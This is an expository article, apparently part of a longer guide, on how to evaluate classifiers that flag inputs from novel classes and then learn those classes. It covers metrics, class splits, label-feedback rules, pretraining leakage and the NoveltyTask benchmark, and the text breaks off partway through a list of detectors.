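# Evaluating classifiers that detect novel classes and then learn them

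## What a detect-then-accommodate pipeline does and what must be measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its builders choose the classes in advance, collect labelled examples of each, and adjust the program's parameters until its outputs match the labels. A wildlife researcher might build one to sort camera-trap photographs into fox, badger and hare. If a raccoon walks past the camera, the classifier has no raccoon class, so it labels the photograph fox, badger or hare.

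Many systems handle inputs from novel classes in two stages. In the detection stage, the system assigns each input to one of its existing classes or flags it as novel. People label some of the flagged inputs, and an update adds the new classes. In the accommodation stage, the updated classifier has to recognize the new classes as well as the original ones. Because the update trains on inputs the detector flagged, a detection error can later look like poor learning.

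The K known classes have labelled examples in the original training set. The N novel classes are absent from that set and appear after deployment. A novel class such as raccoon is still called novel after the system learns it, so that the known classes can be compared before and after the update.

### Why a novel input gets a known label

Ordinary training relies on what the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, that the data contain only a pre-defined set of classes. Most neural classifiers build this assumption into their last step, the softmax function, which exponentiates each class's raw score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The results are positive and sum to one, so the known classes receive all the probability even when the input belongs to none of them. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for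 High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe softmax confidence as a relative score that measures which known class fits best but carries no information about whether any of them fits well. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a network that had learned only the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3.

A classifier can also give a wrong answer with great confidence. Bendale and Boult warned in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015) that softmax gives the nearest class a probability near 1 for points far from all the training data. In a made-up example on a line, the average badger is at 0, the average fox is at 2, and each class's raw score is minus half the squared distance from the input to its average. An input at 0.5, among the badgers, scores −0.125 for badger and −1.125 for fox, and softmax gives badger a probability of 0.73. An input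 at −10, far from every animal in the training set, scores −50 and −72, and softmax gives badger a probability of 0.9999999997.

Better features do not clearly solve this problem. Chen and colleagues tested photographs of 50 known and 50 novel aircraft variants, and accepted an input as known when its highest softmax probability was large enough. When they replaced an older image network, ResNet50, with the stronger DINOv2, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among novel aircraft to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, the share that the system wrongly accepted as known was 48% with ResNet50 and 87% with DINOv2. The comparison is a little unfair because the ResNet50 system was so weak, but an 87% error rate on these aircraft is bad in itself.

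Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods score how unlike the training data an input is, and most compute that score from a classifier's confidence or internal features. Li and colleagues argue that this cannot be reliable, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs need not learn what sets an airplane apart from both. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, a standard detector based on feature distance ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from a familiar class only about 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier may also be unsure about an input that isn't new, such as a blurred photo of a badger when badgers are one of its classes. They conclude that the whole approach is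 misspecified, but an evaluator needs only the weaker claim that detectors err often, and in ways that depend on which classes are novel.

### One photograph through the pipeline

Suppose the raccoon photograph arrives and softmax gives fox 0.21, badger 0.62 and hare 0.17. The simplest detector uses the highest of these, 0.62, as its score. It then applies the rule that *SmoothOperator* (2026) states for current systems: if the score reaches a threshold, return the most probable known class, and otherwise return "unknown". With the threshold at 0.70, the system flags the photograph. (Some detectors use a score that is high for strange inputs, in which case the comparison simply runs the other way.)

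The photograph now joins the flagged queue, which holds everything the detector has flagged, including any mistakes, such as a badger half hidden by a fern. A person labels the photograph "raccoon". That label is part of the feedback, the labelled examples the system receives between the two stages. The label budget, the largest number of inputs that people will label, may run out before anyone reaches the end of the queue.

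The pipeline then updates the classifier to include the new class. Bendale and Boult's update takes little computation because their classifier stores the average feature vector of each class. To add a class, it averages the feature vectors of the labelled examples and stores the result. Engineers can instead retrain the whole classifier on old and new examples together, which is slow, or continue training it on the new examples alone. Training on new examples alone risks catastrophic forgetting, a loss of accuracy on earlier classes.

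Finally, the updated classifier receives a different raccoon photograph and can return "raccoon". The photograph must be different because the classifier could get the original right just by memorizing it.

Much of this depends on the threshold. At 0.60, the system would have labeled the first photograph a badger, and no person would have seen it. If it labeled every raccoon a badger, the update would contain no raccoon class, and the accommodation stage would fail on raccoons because detection had missed them, however well the system learns new classes.

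### Two classification tasks, and how to score them

Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP*, define a separate classification task for each stage. The detection stage is (K+1)-way classification, in which the system chooses one of the K known classes or a single extra label, "novel". The accommodation stage is (K+N)-way classification, in which it chooses among the K known classes and N individual novel classes.

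Suppose wild boar appear at the camera as well as raccoons. K is 3 and N is 2, so the detection stage has four possible answers and the accommodation stage has five. In the detection stage, "novel" is the correct answer for a photograph of either new animal. In the accommodation stage, the only correct answer for a boar is "wild boar", and "raccoon" is an error. A system can therefore score perfectly on (K+1)-way classification and still be unable to tell the two new animals apart. Subtracting one stage's accuracy from the other's also doesn't measure improvement, because the two stages are different tasks.

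Both stages use the standard measures of precision, recall and F1. Precision is how often a particular answer is correct when the classifier gives it. Recall is how often the classifier gives that answer when it is correct. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

Say 1,000 photographs arrive and 100 show novel animals, so that prevalence, the novel share of all incoming inputs, is 10%. The detector flags 120 photographs, and 80 of those really are novel. For the answer "novel":

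precision = 80/120 = 0.67; recall = 80/100 = 0.80; F1 = (2 × 0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.

Precision here means queue precision, the share of flagged photographs that belong to novel classes. A detector that flagged all 1,000 photographs would have perfect recall, a queue precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18.

### Where the formulation comes from

Closed-set classification assumes that only known classes will appear. Open-set recognition, which researchers formalised before 2015, requires a system to reject inputs from unknown classes. Bendale and Boult added the requirement that the system then learn the new classes, and called the result open-world recognition. Their definition has three parts. A recognition function assigns each input to a known class or, through a novelty detector, to a reserved label 0 for "unknown". A labelling process, in practice done by people, names the unknown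 inputs and so yields new classes. An incremental learning function then adds those classes to the recogniser without rebuilding it.

The definition also requires each class's recognition function to limit its "open space risk", roughly the proportion of the region it claims that lies far from every training example. Practitioners tend to leave this condition out. Softmax fails it, as the input at −10 shows. Bendale and Boult's classifier meets it by scoring each class as 1 − distance/τ, up to a constant, where distance is measured from the class average, and as zero beyond the distance τ. An input that scores zero for every class is unknown. With τ set to 3 on the badger-fox line, the classifier flags the input at −10 because it lies 10 from one average and 12 from the other. Bendale and Boult concede that a threshold strict enough to remove open space risk entirely may leave a classifier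 with little or no ability to generalise.

*Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) still describes the cycle in nearly the same form: detect objects, send the unknown ones for annotation, update the model without full retraining, and repeat for as long as the model is in use.

Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, restate the problem with the emphasis on that last part. Inputs arrive in a stream, and the system requests a label for each one it flags and learns from it at once, without an engineer. They criticise earlier open-world learning for doing its learning before deployment. This is a fair description of the 2015 experiments, which supplied perfect labels for each new class regardless of what the detector had flagged, but it is less fair to the 2015 definition. Their version also makes explicit a middle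 period in which a class with few examples counts as "emerging", and the system keeps flagging it as novel until it has seen enough of them (30 in their main tests). For example, the camera system might have a dozen labelled raccoons and still flag the thirteenth.

Definitions of novelty differ. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines it relative to what a particular system has learned from, so a class can be novel to one classifier and known to another. *NovPhy* (2023) presents two competing definitions. SAIL-ON, a US military research programme, defines novelty as a violation of the assumptions in a system's model of the world, while the other definition is a transformation of the elements of an environment.

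*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates three kinds of novelty. A state of the world is a world novelty if it differs from everything in past experience by more than a threshold. It is an observation novelty if the sensor readings it produces differ from all past readings by more than a threshold. It is an agent novelty if the system treats the input as new. The framework also uses regret, which is how much worse the system's action was than the best possible one.

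The useful cases are those where the three differ. A raccoon that the system labels as a badger is an "ignored" novelty. A raccoon that looks exactly like a badger on the night camera is "imperceptible", because no detector could catch it from the image. A badger that the system flags because of a transmission glitch is a "faux" novelty. In a detection test, the raccoons lower recall and the badger lowers queue precision. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022) applied the framework to classifying videos of people and added the case of someone dancing in a shirt of a colour new to the system. The activity is still dancing, so a system that flags it has reacted to what they call nuisance novelty.

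The framework leaves the hard part, deciding what counts as novel, to the dissimilarity function. In *SMART-Vision*, AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) object that the framework gives practitioners no concrete definition of a novel class, and they doubt that a sharp one exists. If the known classes are the animals in a zoo, they ask, does "bear" cover the extinct California grizzly, and does "tiger" cover the thylacine, a marsupial known as the Tasmanian tiger? Most researchers avoid the question by training on some classes of an existing dataset and holding out the rest as novel classes. This is probably good enough for an evaluation, provided that nobody mistakes the result for a measure of novelty in general.

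### Four questions, and the one number that hides them

A full evaluation has to measure how well the system detects novel classes, how well it learns them, how much performance it loses on the known classes, and what resources it uses.

Detection is measured by recall on novel inputs and the precision of the queue of flagged inputs, and learning by how often the updated classifier correctly labels inputs from each novel class. Varshney and colleagues found that scores on novel classes remained well below those on known classes even after the update, and attributed this partly to the small number of examples.

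The pipeline loses accuracy on known classes in two ways. The detector flags as novel some known inputs that the old classifier would have labeled correctly, and the updated classifier mislabels others. Forgetting is only one cause of the mislabeling. The method of Kaymak and colleagues does not change the network's parameters after deployment, so it cannot cause forgetting, but accuracy on the original classes still fell slightly because the classifier had to choose among more classes.

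Most of the pipeline's cost is human labelling, so Prijatelj and colleagues let the evaluator cap the number of labels. *Deep Active Learning in the Open World* uses a detector to choose which inputs annotators should label.

Three invented versions of the camera system each received the same 1,000 photographs in the detection stage, then a fresh set of 1,000 with the same mix of 900 known and 100 novel animals. Before any update, the classifier named 95% of known animals correctly.

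| | Never flags or updates | Flags selectively | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs flagged | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Known inputs wrongly flagged | 0 of 900 | 40 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Labels used | 0 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Novel inputs named correctly after the update | 0 of 100 | 63 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Known inputs named correctly after the update | 855 of 900 | 792 of 900 | 783 of 900 |
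| Overall accuracy after the update | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The accuracy in the bottom row is the same for a system that learned nothing, a system that gave up seven points on known animals to learn two new ones, and a system that made people label every photograph. Varshney and colleagues specifically warn evaluators about the last kind, which flags everything, because it collects the most feedback and is penalized only in the detection stage. Bendale and Boult warn of a related problem in detection, where rejecting everything earns a high accuracy if most test inputs are novel.

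The three systems tie on accuracy only because of the proportion of photographs that show novel animals. If that proportion were half and each system kept its success rates from the table, their accuracies would be 47.5%, 75.5% and 79.5%.

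## Designing the test: classes, data splits and who receives labels

The three camera systems tied on accuracy only because 10% of the photographs showed novel animals. The test's designer sets that percentage, picks the novel classes, divides the photographs between the stages and decides which labels the system gets before its update. The choice of labels determines whether the test measures detection and learning as one pipeline or as two separate skills.

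### Which classes to hold out

An evaluator who holds out classes from an existing dataset can choose ones that resemble the known classes (raccoon, for a classifier that knows badger) or remote ones (a delivery van). This choice affects the scores and can change which detector ranks first. *OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used remote-sensing images with 94 known classes to measure how often a detector rates a random novel image as more unusual than a random known one. A detector that scores images by their highest softmax probability did this 88.4% of the time for similar novel classes and 93.9% for remote ones. A detector that uses Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the class averages adjusted for how widely the features spread, did worse than the softmax detector on similar classes (83.5%) but better on remote ones (96.5%).

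It is better to hold out both novel classes that are similar to the known ones and novel classes that are remote from them, and to report the results separately, because a camera in real use will photograph both. If an evaluator can use only one kind, similar classes make the more useful test. Distance-based detectors fall short on them, as *SHELS* (Gummadi, Kent and colleagues, 2022) points out. Remote classes are easier to detect and also easier to learn, since a classifier has little trouble telling a van from a badger once it has a few labelled vans, so a test made only of remote classes overstates performance at both stages. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images, sorts its novel inputs into near, far, extreme and synthetic.

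Similarity among the novel classes also matters, but only in the accommodation stage. If the two novel classes were raccoon and raccoon dog, a detector might easily flag both while the updated classifier kept confusing them with each other.

Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *NovelCraft*, object to holding out classes from datasets such as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They call such tests too optimistic because each image shows one large, well-centred object. Their alternative uses scenes from a modified version of the video game Minecraft, where a novel object may sit at the edge of the view or behind something else. Of the 20,988 images in the test episodes with a novelty, only 3,530 pass their filter, which requires the novelty to fill at least 1% of the pixels. These scenes are much closer to camera-trap images, which often show only the tail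 of an animal leaving the frame.

The number of classes is a separate setting. *OpenCML* (2025) repeats its text-classification tests with 25% to 75% of the classes known at the start. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) used 5, 10, 25 and 50 novel classes, with 2,500 novel images in every test. This keeps prevalence constant but reduces the images per novel class from 500 to 50. One system's score fell from 0.59 to 0.40, and both the larger number of classes and the smaller number of examples per class may have contributed.

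### How many class splits to run

A test needs more than one split into known and novel classes, because a system may happen to suit the classes held out. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) treats the first six classes of CIFAR-10 as known and the last four (frog, horse, ship and truck) as novel. There are 210 ways to choose six classes from ten, and results from this split provide little evidence about the other 209.

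How many splits an evaluator needs depends mostly on how many novel classes each one contains. Bendale and Boult ran three splits and found a standard deviation of about one percentage point, but each of their splits had hundreds of classes over which individual quirks could average out. For the system whose score fell from 0.59 to 0.40, the standard deviation over five runs was 1.7 points with 5 novel classes and 3.4 points with 10, but below one point with 25 or 50. (Those runs also differed in the images and their order, so the choice of classes doesn't explain all of the spread.)

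With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 3.4/√5, or 1.5 points. Reducing that to half a point would take about 46 runs. Running both systems on the same splits and comparing them split by split takes fewer runs, since a hard set of classes lowers both scores. Jafarzadeh and colleagues used paired statistical tests for this or a similar reason.

### Keeping the inputs apart

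The detection and accommodation tests must not share inputs, for the same reason that the raccoon example needed a second photograph. If an evaluator reused the 1,000 photographs from the detection stage, a program that only stored labelled photographs and looked them up would name the 80 flagged novel ones correctly. Its score of at least 80% on novel animals would measure the detector's recall again, even though the program couldn't recognise any new raccoon.

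Near-copies cause the same problem. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) finds accuracy about 14 points higher on test images that have a near-identical twin in a model's pretraining data than on images that have none. Camera traps shoot bursts of near-identical images, so an evaluator should assign a whole burst, and preferably a whole night, to one stage.

The known-class images in a detection test should also be new to the classifier. A classifier is usually more confident on images it trained on, so reusing them would understate how often it mistakes known classes for novel ones. Kaymak and colleagues avoid this on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. They train the initial classifier on 450 images of each known class, build the stream that arrives after deployment from 50 images of every class, known and novel, and keep the dataset's test images for the final score.

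Setting the threshold also requires data, and evaluators often make the mistake of tuning it on the same novel classes that the test will use. Jafarzadeh and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of the known images in a validation set, which requires no novel inputs. Bendale and Boult treated some of the training classes as unknown and tuned on those. Feeney and colleagues reserved five novel classes for validation and tested on 44 others. Kaymak and colleagues chose thresholds that made precision and recall on novel inputs roughly equal. That requires labelled novel inputs, which nobody has on the first day of deployment.

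### Prevalence and order of arrival

Many tests make half of the inputs novel. Jafarzadeh and colleagues mix 2,500 known images with 2,500 novel ones, and the stream that Kaymak and colleagues use has as many novel classes as known ones, with 50 images of each. This gives plenty of novel inputs to score, but novel inputs are much rarer in most deployments, so the flagged queue looks cleaner in the test than it would in use. The detector with a queue precision of 0.67 at 10% prevalence would reach 0.95 at 50%. An evaluator can collect equal numbers to measure success on each class, then draw streams from that collection at the prevalence expected in use, or at two or three values if nobody knows it. Bendale and Boult's error measure adds the error rate on known inputs to the share of unknown inputs that the system fails to reject. Each rate has its own denominator, so the measure doesn't depend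 on prevalence, but it also gives no information about the queue.

Inputs can arrive together or over time. Jafarzadeh and colleagues define a stream as a series of time steps with some inputs at each. They call it a data point stream if every step has exactly one input, and a batch stream otherwise. A single batch, with one detection stage followed by one update, is the easiest design to analyse, and it suits a team that reviews its camera photographs once a month. In a stream, learning from an early raccoon can help the system with later ones, and the same images can serve both stages as long as the system answers each one before learning from it.

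When a test presents data as a stream, the results depend on the order. Kaymak and colleagues run one version with all classes shuffled together and another where groups of new classes arrive one after the other, which is much harder for some methods. Neither order is very realistic. Raccoons, for example, arrive by season, and several may turn up in one night. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists building benchmarks from time-ordered footage, such as surveillance or robot video, as an open challenge.

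### Five rules for handing out labels

The test needs a rule for which photographs receive labels. Suppose the 100 novel photographs show 60 raccoons and 40 boars, and the detector flags 56 raccoons, 24 boars and 40 known animals. For each rule, the table lists the labels that reach the update and the number of photographs a person would have to look at to supply those labels outside a laboratory.

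| Feedback rule | Raccoon labels | Boar labels | Known-animal labels | Photographs inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every novel input | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged inputs only | 56 | 24 | 0 | 120 |
| Every flagged input | 56 | 24 | 40 | 120 |
| Budget of 60, drawn at random from the queue | 28 (expected) | 12 (expected) | 20 (expected) | 60 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the system gets labels for every novel input, the detector has no influence on the second stage, because the update would receive the same 100 labels with the detector switched off. Someone would also have to look at all 1,000 photographs to find the 20 novel animals that the detector missed, which would make the detector unnecessary. This rule is still useful as a control, because it shows how well the system learns when detection errors don't affect which labels it receives.

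Labels for correctly flagged inputs link the stages, since a missed boar is now a lost training example. False flags, however, disappear without consequence. The evaluator's program discards the 40 known animals using the answer key, while a real team would have to look at each one to find out that it was a badger. The rule therefore favours the flag-everything system that Varshney and colleagues warn about. (NoveltyTask, the evaluation they built, also ties the labels to the flags, and the next section works through it.)

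Labelling every flagged input is closer to what people do in practice. Kaymak and colleagues follow this rule, and their system ignores labels that belong to the original classes. Another system could use those labels to improve its recognition of the original classes, so the evaluator should decide in advance how all systems under comparison will treat them. The number of examples after which a class stops counting as emerging also affects how many labels a system requests. With a threshold of 30 instead of 50, their system made about 26% fewer requests and lost 0.36% in accuracy. Labelling every flagged input still rewards a system that flags everything, unless the evaluator reports the number of labels next to the accuracy.

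Fixing the number of labels solves this problem. With 60 labels, the selective detector would yield 40 novel examples on average, compared with six for a detector that flags all 1,000 photographs. Misses and false flags then both reduce what the system can learn, as they do when a team has one annotator with only an afternoon to label.

The outcome depends on which 60 photographs are drawn from the queue. If the queue of 120 held only two boars, a random draw of 60 would miss both with probability (60/120) × (59/119), or about one in four, and the updated classifier would then have no boar class. An evaluator should therefore repeat the draw several times and say whether it was random, in order of arrival, or most unusual first. For a system that people will use, I would run the main test with the label budget and the control with labels for every novel input.

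If the system receives no labels, it has to group the flagged inputs into classes by itself, which researchers call category discovery. According to the survey *Category Discovery* (2025), the generalized version allows the unlabelled data to contain known classes as well as novel ones, and the continual version adds new data over time. Even without labels, a test can indirectly give the system feedback. *MedXplore* (2026), which applies category discovery to medical images, follows earlier work in assuming that the system knows the total number of classes beforehand. A system that identifies species in camera images would not know how many new species had moved in.

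The system of Jafarzadeh and colleagues does not use that number. It waits until it has collected 250 flagged images, clusters them, rejects clusters that are too scattered, and turns each remaining cluster of at least 20 images into a class. With five novel classes, the combined score for known and novel images was 0.48 without adaptation, 0.57 with clustering and 0.72 with human labels. With 50 novel classes, the scores were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.52.

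Scoring is harder without labels, because clusters have no class names to compare with the true ones. For novel images, Jafarzadeh and colleagues use a measure called B3. For each image, it computes the share of the image's cluster that belongs to its true class (precision) and the share of its true class that landed in its cluster (recall). If the system split 60 raccoons into two pure clusters of 30, precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and the combined F score 0.67. One of their systems put tree trunks in one cluster and treetops in another, while the dataset labeled trees by species. The clusters were sensible but lowered the score, and the researchers advise having people check the clusters as well.

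### The 2015 protocol and the objection to it

Bendale and Boult ran the best-known experiments in which every novel input receives a label. They divided the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet 2010 image collection into 500 known and 500 unknown. In one experiment, the system began with 50 known classes and added 50 at a time until it had 200. In the other, it began with 200 and added 100 at a time until it had 500. At each step, they tested the system on the classes learned so far, first alone and then mixed with 100, 200 or 500 unknown classes.

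The system also never learned a class that it had first had to detect. Every class it added came from the known half, with all labels correct, and the unknown half supplied only test images for it to reject. A detector that missed every unknown image would therefore have received the same training data as a perfect one.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues, who include Boult, later called this evaluation fundamentally flawed. They objected that earlier open-world tests supplied labels for all unknowns, "not just those detected", which made performance unrealistically good. A test that also labels the unknown images the detector missed cannot measure how those misses harm the classifier's update.

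In their 2015 paper, Bendale and Boult wrote that they presumed perfect labels, and that mistakes in testing would only change the workload of the human labellers. This is true of false flags, which waste the labellers' time, but not of misses, which the labellers never see. They also predicted that using the test results for training would compound the errors and widen the gaps between algorithms, which is a good reason to have done it. I think the objection holds. It doesn't undermine the experiments' results on rejecting unknown images or on adding classes with little computation, but it does mean that the experiments showed these two things separately.

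*REAL-OW* (2026), a system that finds and names objects within images, continues this practice. Its two benchmarks introduce 20 new classes per task and supply the labels for the current task on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the detector found earlier. Kaymak and colleagues also gave perfect detection to the seven methods they compared with their own, but this put their own system at a disadvantage, since it had to detect novel images itself, and it still came out ahead. Giving perfect detection to competing methods is fair, unlike giving it to the system being evaluated.

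### Two recent attempts to join the stages

Gummadi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had rarely examined detection and accommodation together. Two projects from 2025 set out to study them together, but only one connects the two stages.

The OpenHAIV software of Xiang and colleagues runs a detector, a clustering step and a class-incremental update in sequence. In its main experiment, a classifier learns 94 classes of remote-sensing images, then receives unlabelled images from those classes and 95 new ones, and must learn to classify all 189. Accuracy was 91% after the first session and between 29% and 51% after the second, depending on the detector and the update method. The best detector did not always produce the best pipeline. With one popular update method, a detector that was 60% accurate on novel images led to a final accuracy of 34%, while one that was 55% accurate led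 to 50%.

Xiang and colleagues blame the drop on noise in the newly discovered classes. This is plausible, but forgetting could also explain much of it, and the experiment has no run with correct labels to tell the two apart. Their separate experiments with labelled data can't serve as the control because they use a different schedule of about 20 classes per session.

In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti and colleagues test detection and learning separately, although they describe the study as unified. For detection, six CIFAR-10 classes are known and four are novel. For learning, seven are known and three arrive later, each with 1, 5 or 10 labelled examples that the experimenters supply. The two tests also use different networks. Because detection errors cannot reach the learning stage, the best learning method's 84.7% accuracy with 10 examples per new class measures learning from clean labels.

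### Classes that the backbone has already seen

Most current systems start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large dataset, and add a small classifier on top. The backbone turns each input into a list of features for the classifier. An evaluator can hide raccoons from the small classifier, but the backbone may have trained on thousands of them. In that case, its features separate raccoons from badgers before the test begins, which makes raccoons easier both to detect as a new class and to learn.

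This is the other half of Jafarzadeh and colleagues' objection, and it applies to the Extreme Value Machine, a 2017 successor of the 2015 classifier. Its test used features from a network trained on ImageNet 2012, then treated some of that dataset's 1,000 classes as unknown. The 2015 test avoided the problem because it used hand-designed image features. Jafarzadeh and colleagues' own test treats all 1,000 classes as known and takes its novel images from 166 classes that are in the 2010 release but not the 2012 one. This fix takes almost no extra work, but it only works if the evaluator can find classes that the backbone wasn't trained on.

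Kaymak and colleagues instead use a backbone pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes, after its makers removed the 389 that resemble classes in the three test datasets. With this backbone their system averaged 67% accuracy, against 88% with DINOv2, a larger network trained on images without labels. The gap doesn't measure leakage, because the networks differ in size and training data. Even when they trained on all classes at once, the smaller network reached only 72% and DINOv2 90%.

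They describe DINOv2 as free of class leakage, and *REAL-OW* calls pretraining without labels standard practice for keeping future classes hidden. I don't find this fully convincing, because a model that never sees the label "raccoon" can still see pictures of raccoons during pretraining. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 still does badly on certain categories and suggests that uneven coverage in its pretraining images may be the cause. If so, whether a class was in those images matters even without labels.

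Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, make the problem worse because they also learn the class names. The training data for CLIP, the best known of these models, are not public, so outsiders cannot retrain it without raccoons. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tried to make it forget classes instead. They estimated how important each parameter was to the classes to be forgotten and to other data. If a parameter was much more important to the forgotten classes, they shrank it roughly in proportion, so one that was ten times as important to those classes as to the other data might keep a tenth of its value. They then taught the classes back with 1 to 16 examples each. CoOp, which adapts CLIP by tuning its text prompt, averaged 71.4% accuracy on the original model and 15.3% on the altered one.

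That drop probably overstates the effect. Before seeing any examples, the altered model scored 0.035%, while random guessing among as many as 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. A model that had never seen the classes should do no worse than guessing, so the procedure seems to have pushed the model away from the right answers. However, Kravets and colleagues saw a similar trend when they trained CLIP models from scratch with and without certain classes.

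However, *Delving into Spectral Clustering with Vision-Language Representations* (2026) concludes that leakage does not explain CLIP's advantage in image clustering. It repeated its tests with versions of CLIP whose training data overlap with four of the test datasets by about 1% or less, and the results were as good or better. But this rules out only memorised images as the cause, because CLIP is still familiar with classes, such as cats, that appear in many of its other training images.

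Whether such familiarity spoils a test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The test fairly supports the claim that a system will cope with new animals at a camera if the backbone's pretraining covered those animals about as well as the held-out ones. It doesn't support the claim that the system learned a class from ten labels, and it isn't a fair test for classes that will be new to everybody, like the emerging diseases that Kravets and colleagues mention.

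One response is to test on specialised material, and the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends pathology slides and satellite images. On one of the industrial tasks in *ICONIC-444*, three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised detectors, which suggests that their strength elsewhere comes at least partly from familiar classes.

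Another is to measure which concepts the backbone already recognises. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, define novelty separately for each model. They take 2,000 ordinary images, find each one's highest similarity to any of 553 concept phrases, and set the model's threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. A model recognises a concept in an image if their similarity exceeds its threshold. Across 37 vision-language models, the share of recognised image-concept pairs ran from 1.3% to 79.8%, so a class can be novel to one backbone and familiar to another. Newer models did not reliably recognise more, as those from 2025 averaged 72.5%, against 74.6% for those from 2024.

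An evaluator could run the same check on the held-out classes and report the recognised classes separately. The check would catch only part of the leakage, since image features that match the phrase "a photo of a raccoon" poorly may still carry information about raccoons.

Checking whether a language model has already seen the held-out classes is almost pointless, because training data drawn from a large part of the web covers nearly any topic that a text benchmark could hold out. *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a multilingual text benchmark, makes use of this. Its prompt gives a language model the names of the known classes and a set of texts, and asks it to work out how many new classes there are and name them. A model that answers "sport" has matched the texts to a class it had already learned, and the test measures how well it does this matching.

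## A complete example: the NoveltyTask evaluation

NoveltyTask is the clearest published test in which a system learns only from the novel inputs its own detector caught. Varshney and colleagues ran it in 2023 with BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. A current model would probably beat their scores, but the design is still useful, and the published tables are detailed enough to work out where most of the errors occurred.

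### Two hundred reviewers

The task is authorship attribution, which means identifying who wrote a text. Each class is one Amazon product reviewer. Of the 200 reviewers, 100 are known and 100 are novel. The classifier trains on 500 reviews by each known reviewer, or 50,000 in all. The detection stage uses 100 other reviews by each of the 200 reviewers, so 10,000 of its 20,000 inputs are novel. The accommodation stage uses another 500 reviews by each of the 200 reviewers, or 100,000 in all, none of which appear in the detection stage.

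Reviewers make good classes for this evaluation because whether a reviewer is new is a matter of fact. With animal classes, someone has to decide whether "bear" covers the California grizzly. The novel reviewers also resemble the known ones, since they all write the same kind of text for the same website.

Leakage was probably small because BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, whereas a current language model may well have been trained on these reviews. A person who reviews only guitar strings is easy to recognise by topic. This does little harm to a test of the pipeline, but it makes the scores weak evidence about recognising writing style.

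### What the system gets back

In the detection stage the system gives each review x an answer, pred(x), which is either a known reviewer's number from 1 to K or 0 for "novel". If y is the review's true author and Eval_Det is the set of 20,000 detection reviews, the feedback set is

D^F = {(x, y) in Eval_Det : y is not in {1, …, K} and pred(x) = 0}.

A review is added to the set, labeled with its true author, only if that author is novel and the system flagged the review. Suppose reviewer 137 is novel. If the system flags one of that person's reviews, it gets the review back with the label 137. If it attributes the review to known reviewer 12, it gets nothing back, not even notice of the mistake. It also gets nothing back when it wrongly flags a review by reviewer 12.

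The feedback set can therefore lack some novel classes, but this did not happen in the main experiment. When the simplest detector flagged 10,000 reviews, it caught between 55 and 95 of each novel reviewer's 100 reviews, and between 76 and 85 for most of these reviewers. So roughly 8,000 flags were correct, and the other 2,000 were on reviews by known reviewers.

None of the tested systems used the information in those 2,000 wrong flags. A system that flags 10,000 reviews and receives 8,000 labels can infer that the other 2,000 reviews were written by known reviewers, and it could use them to correct its detector without requesting more labels.

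### Scoring over a range of reports

Detection scores depend heavily on the threshold, so Varshney and colleagues avoid choosing one. They sort the 20,000 reviews by the detector's confidence, flag the 1,000 with the lowest confidence as novel, and compute precision, recall and F1 on the 101-way task (100 reviewers plus "novel"). They repeat this with the lowest 2,000, and so on, then plot the scores against the number of flagged reviews. The detector's overall result is the area under the curve.

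The accommodation stage follows the same steps. For each number of flags, they collect the feedback those flags would have produced, update the classifier with it, and test the result on the 100,000 accommodation reviews. The main experiment has ten points on each curve, six detectors and three ways of updating, so it requires 180 updated classifiers.

This method suits a two-stage test because all systems flag the same number of inputs at each point on the curve, so no system can collect extra feedback by flagging everything. It also lets an evaluator compare detectors whose scores have different scales.

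The area is hard to interpret, though, because its maximum is well below 1. With 1,000 flags, even a perfect detector finds only a tenth of the novel reviews, so its F1 for the answer "novel" cannot exceed 2 × 1 × 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.18. The area is therefore only useful for comparing systems on the same test. The accommodation curves also stop at 10,000 flags, which is exactly the number of novel reviews, and nobody running a live system would know that number. The test never requires a system to pick a threshold, although every deployed system has to.

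The area can also rank detectors differently from any single point on the curve. Besides the highest softmax probability, Varshney and colleagues tried five detectors:

- Euclidean distance treats the 100 probabilities as coordinates and flags the reviews farthest from the rest.
- Mahalanobis distance does the same after adjusting for how the probabilities vary together.
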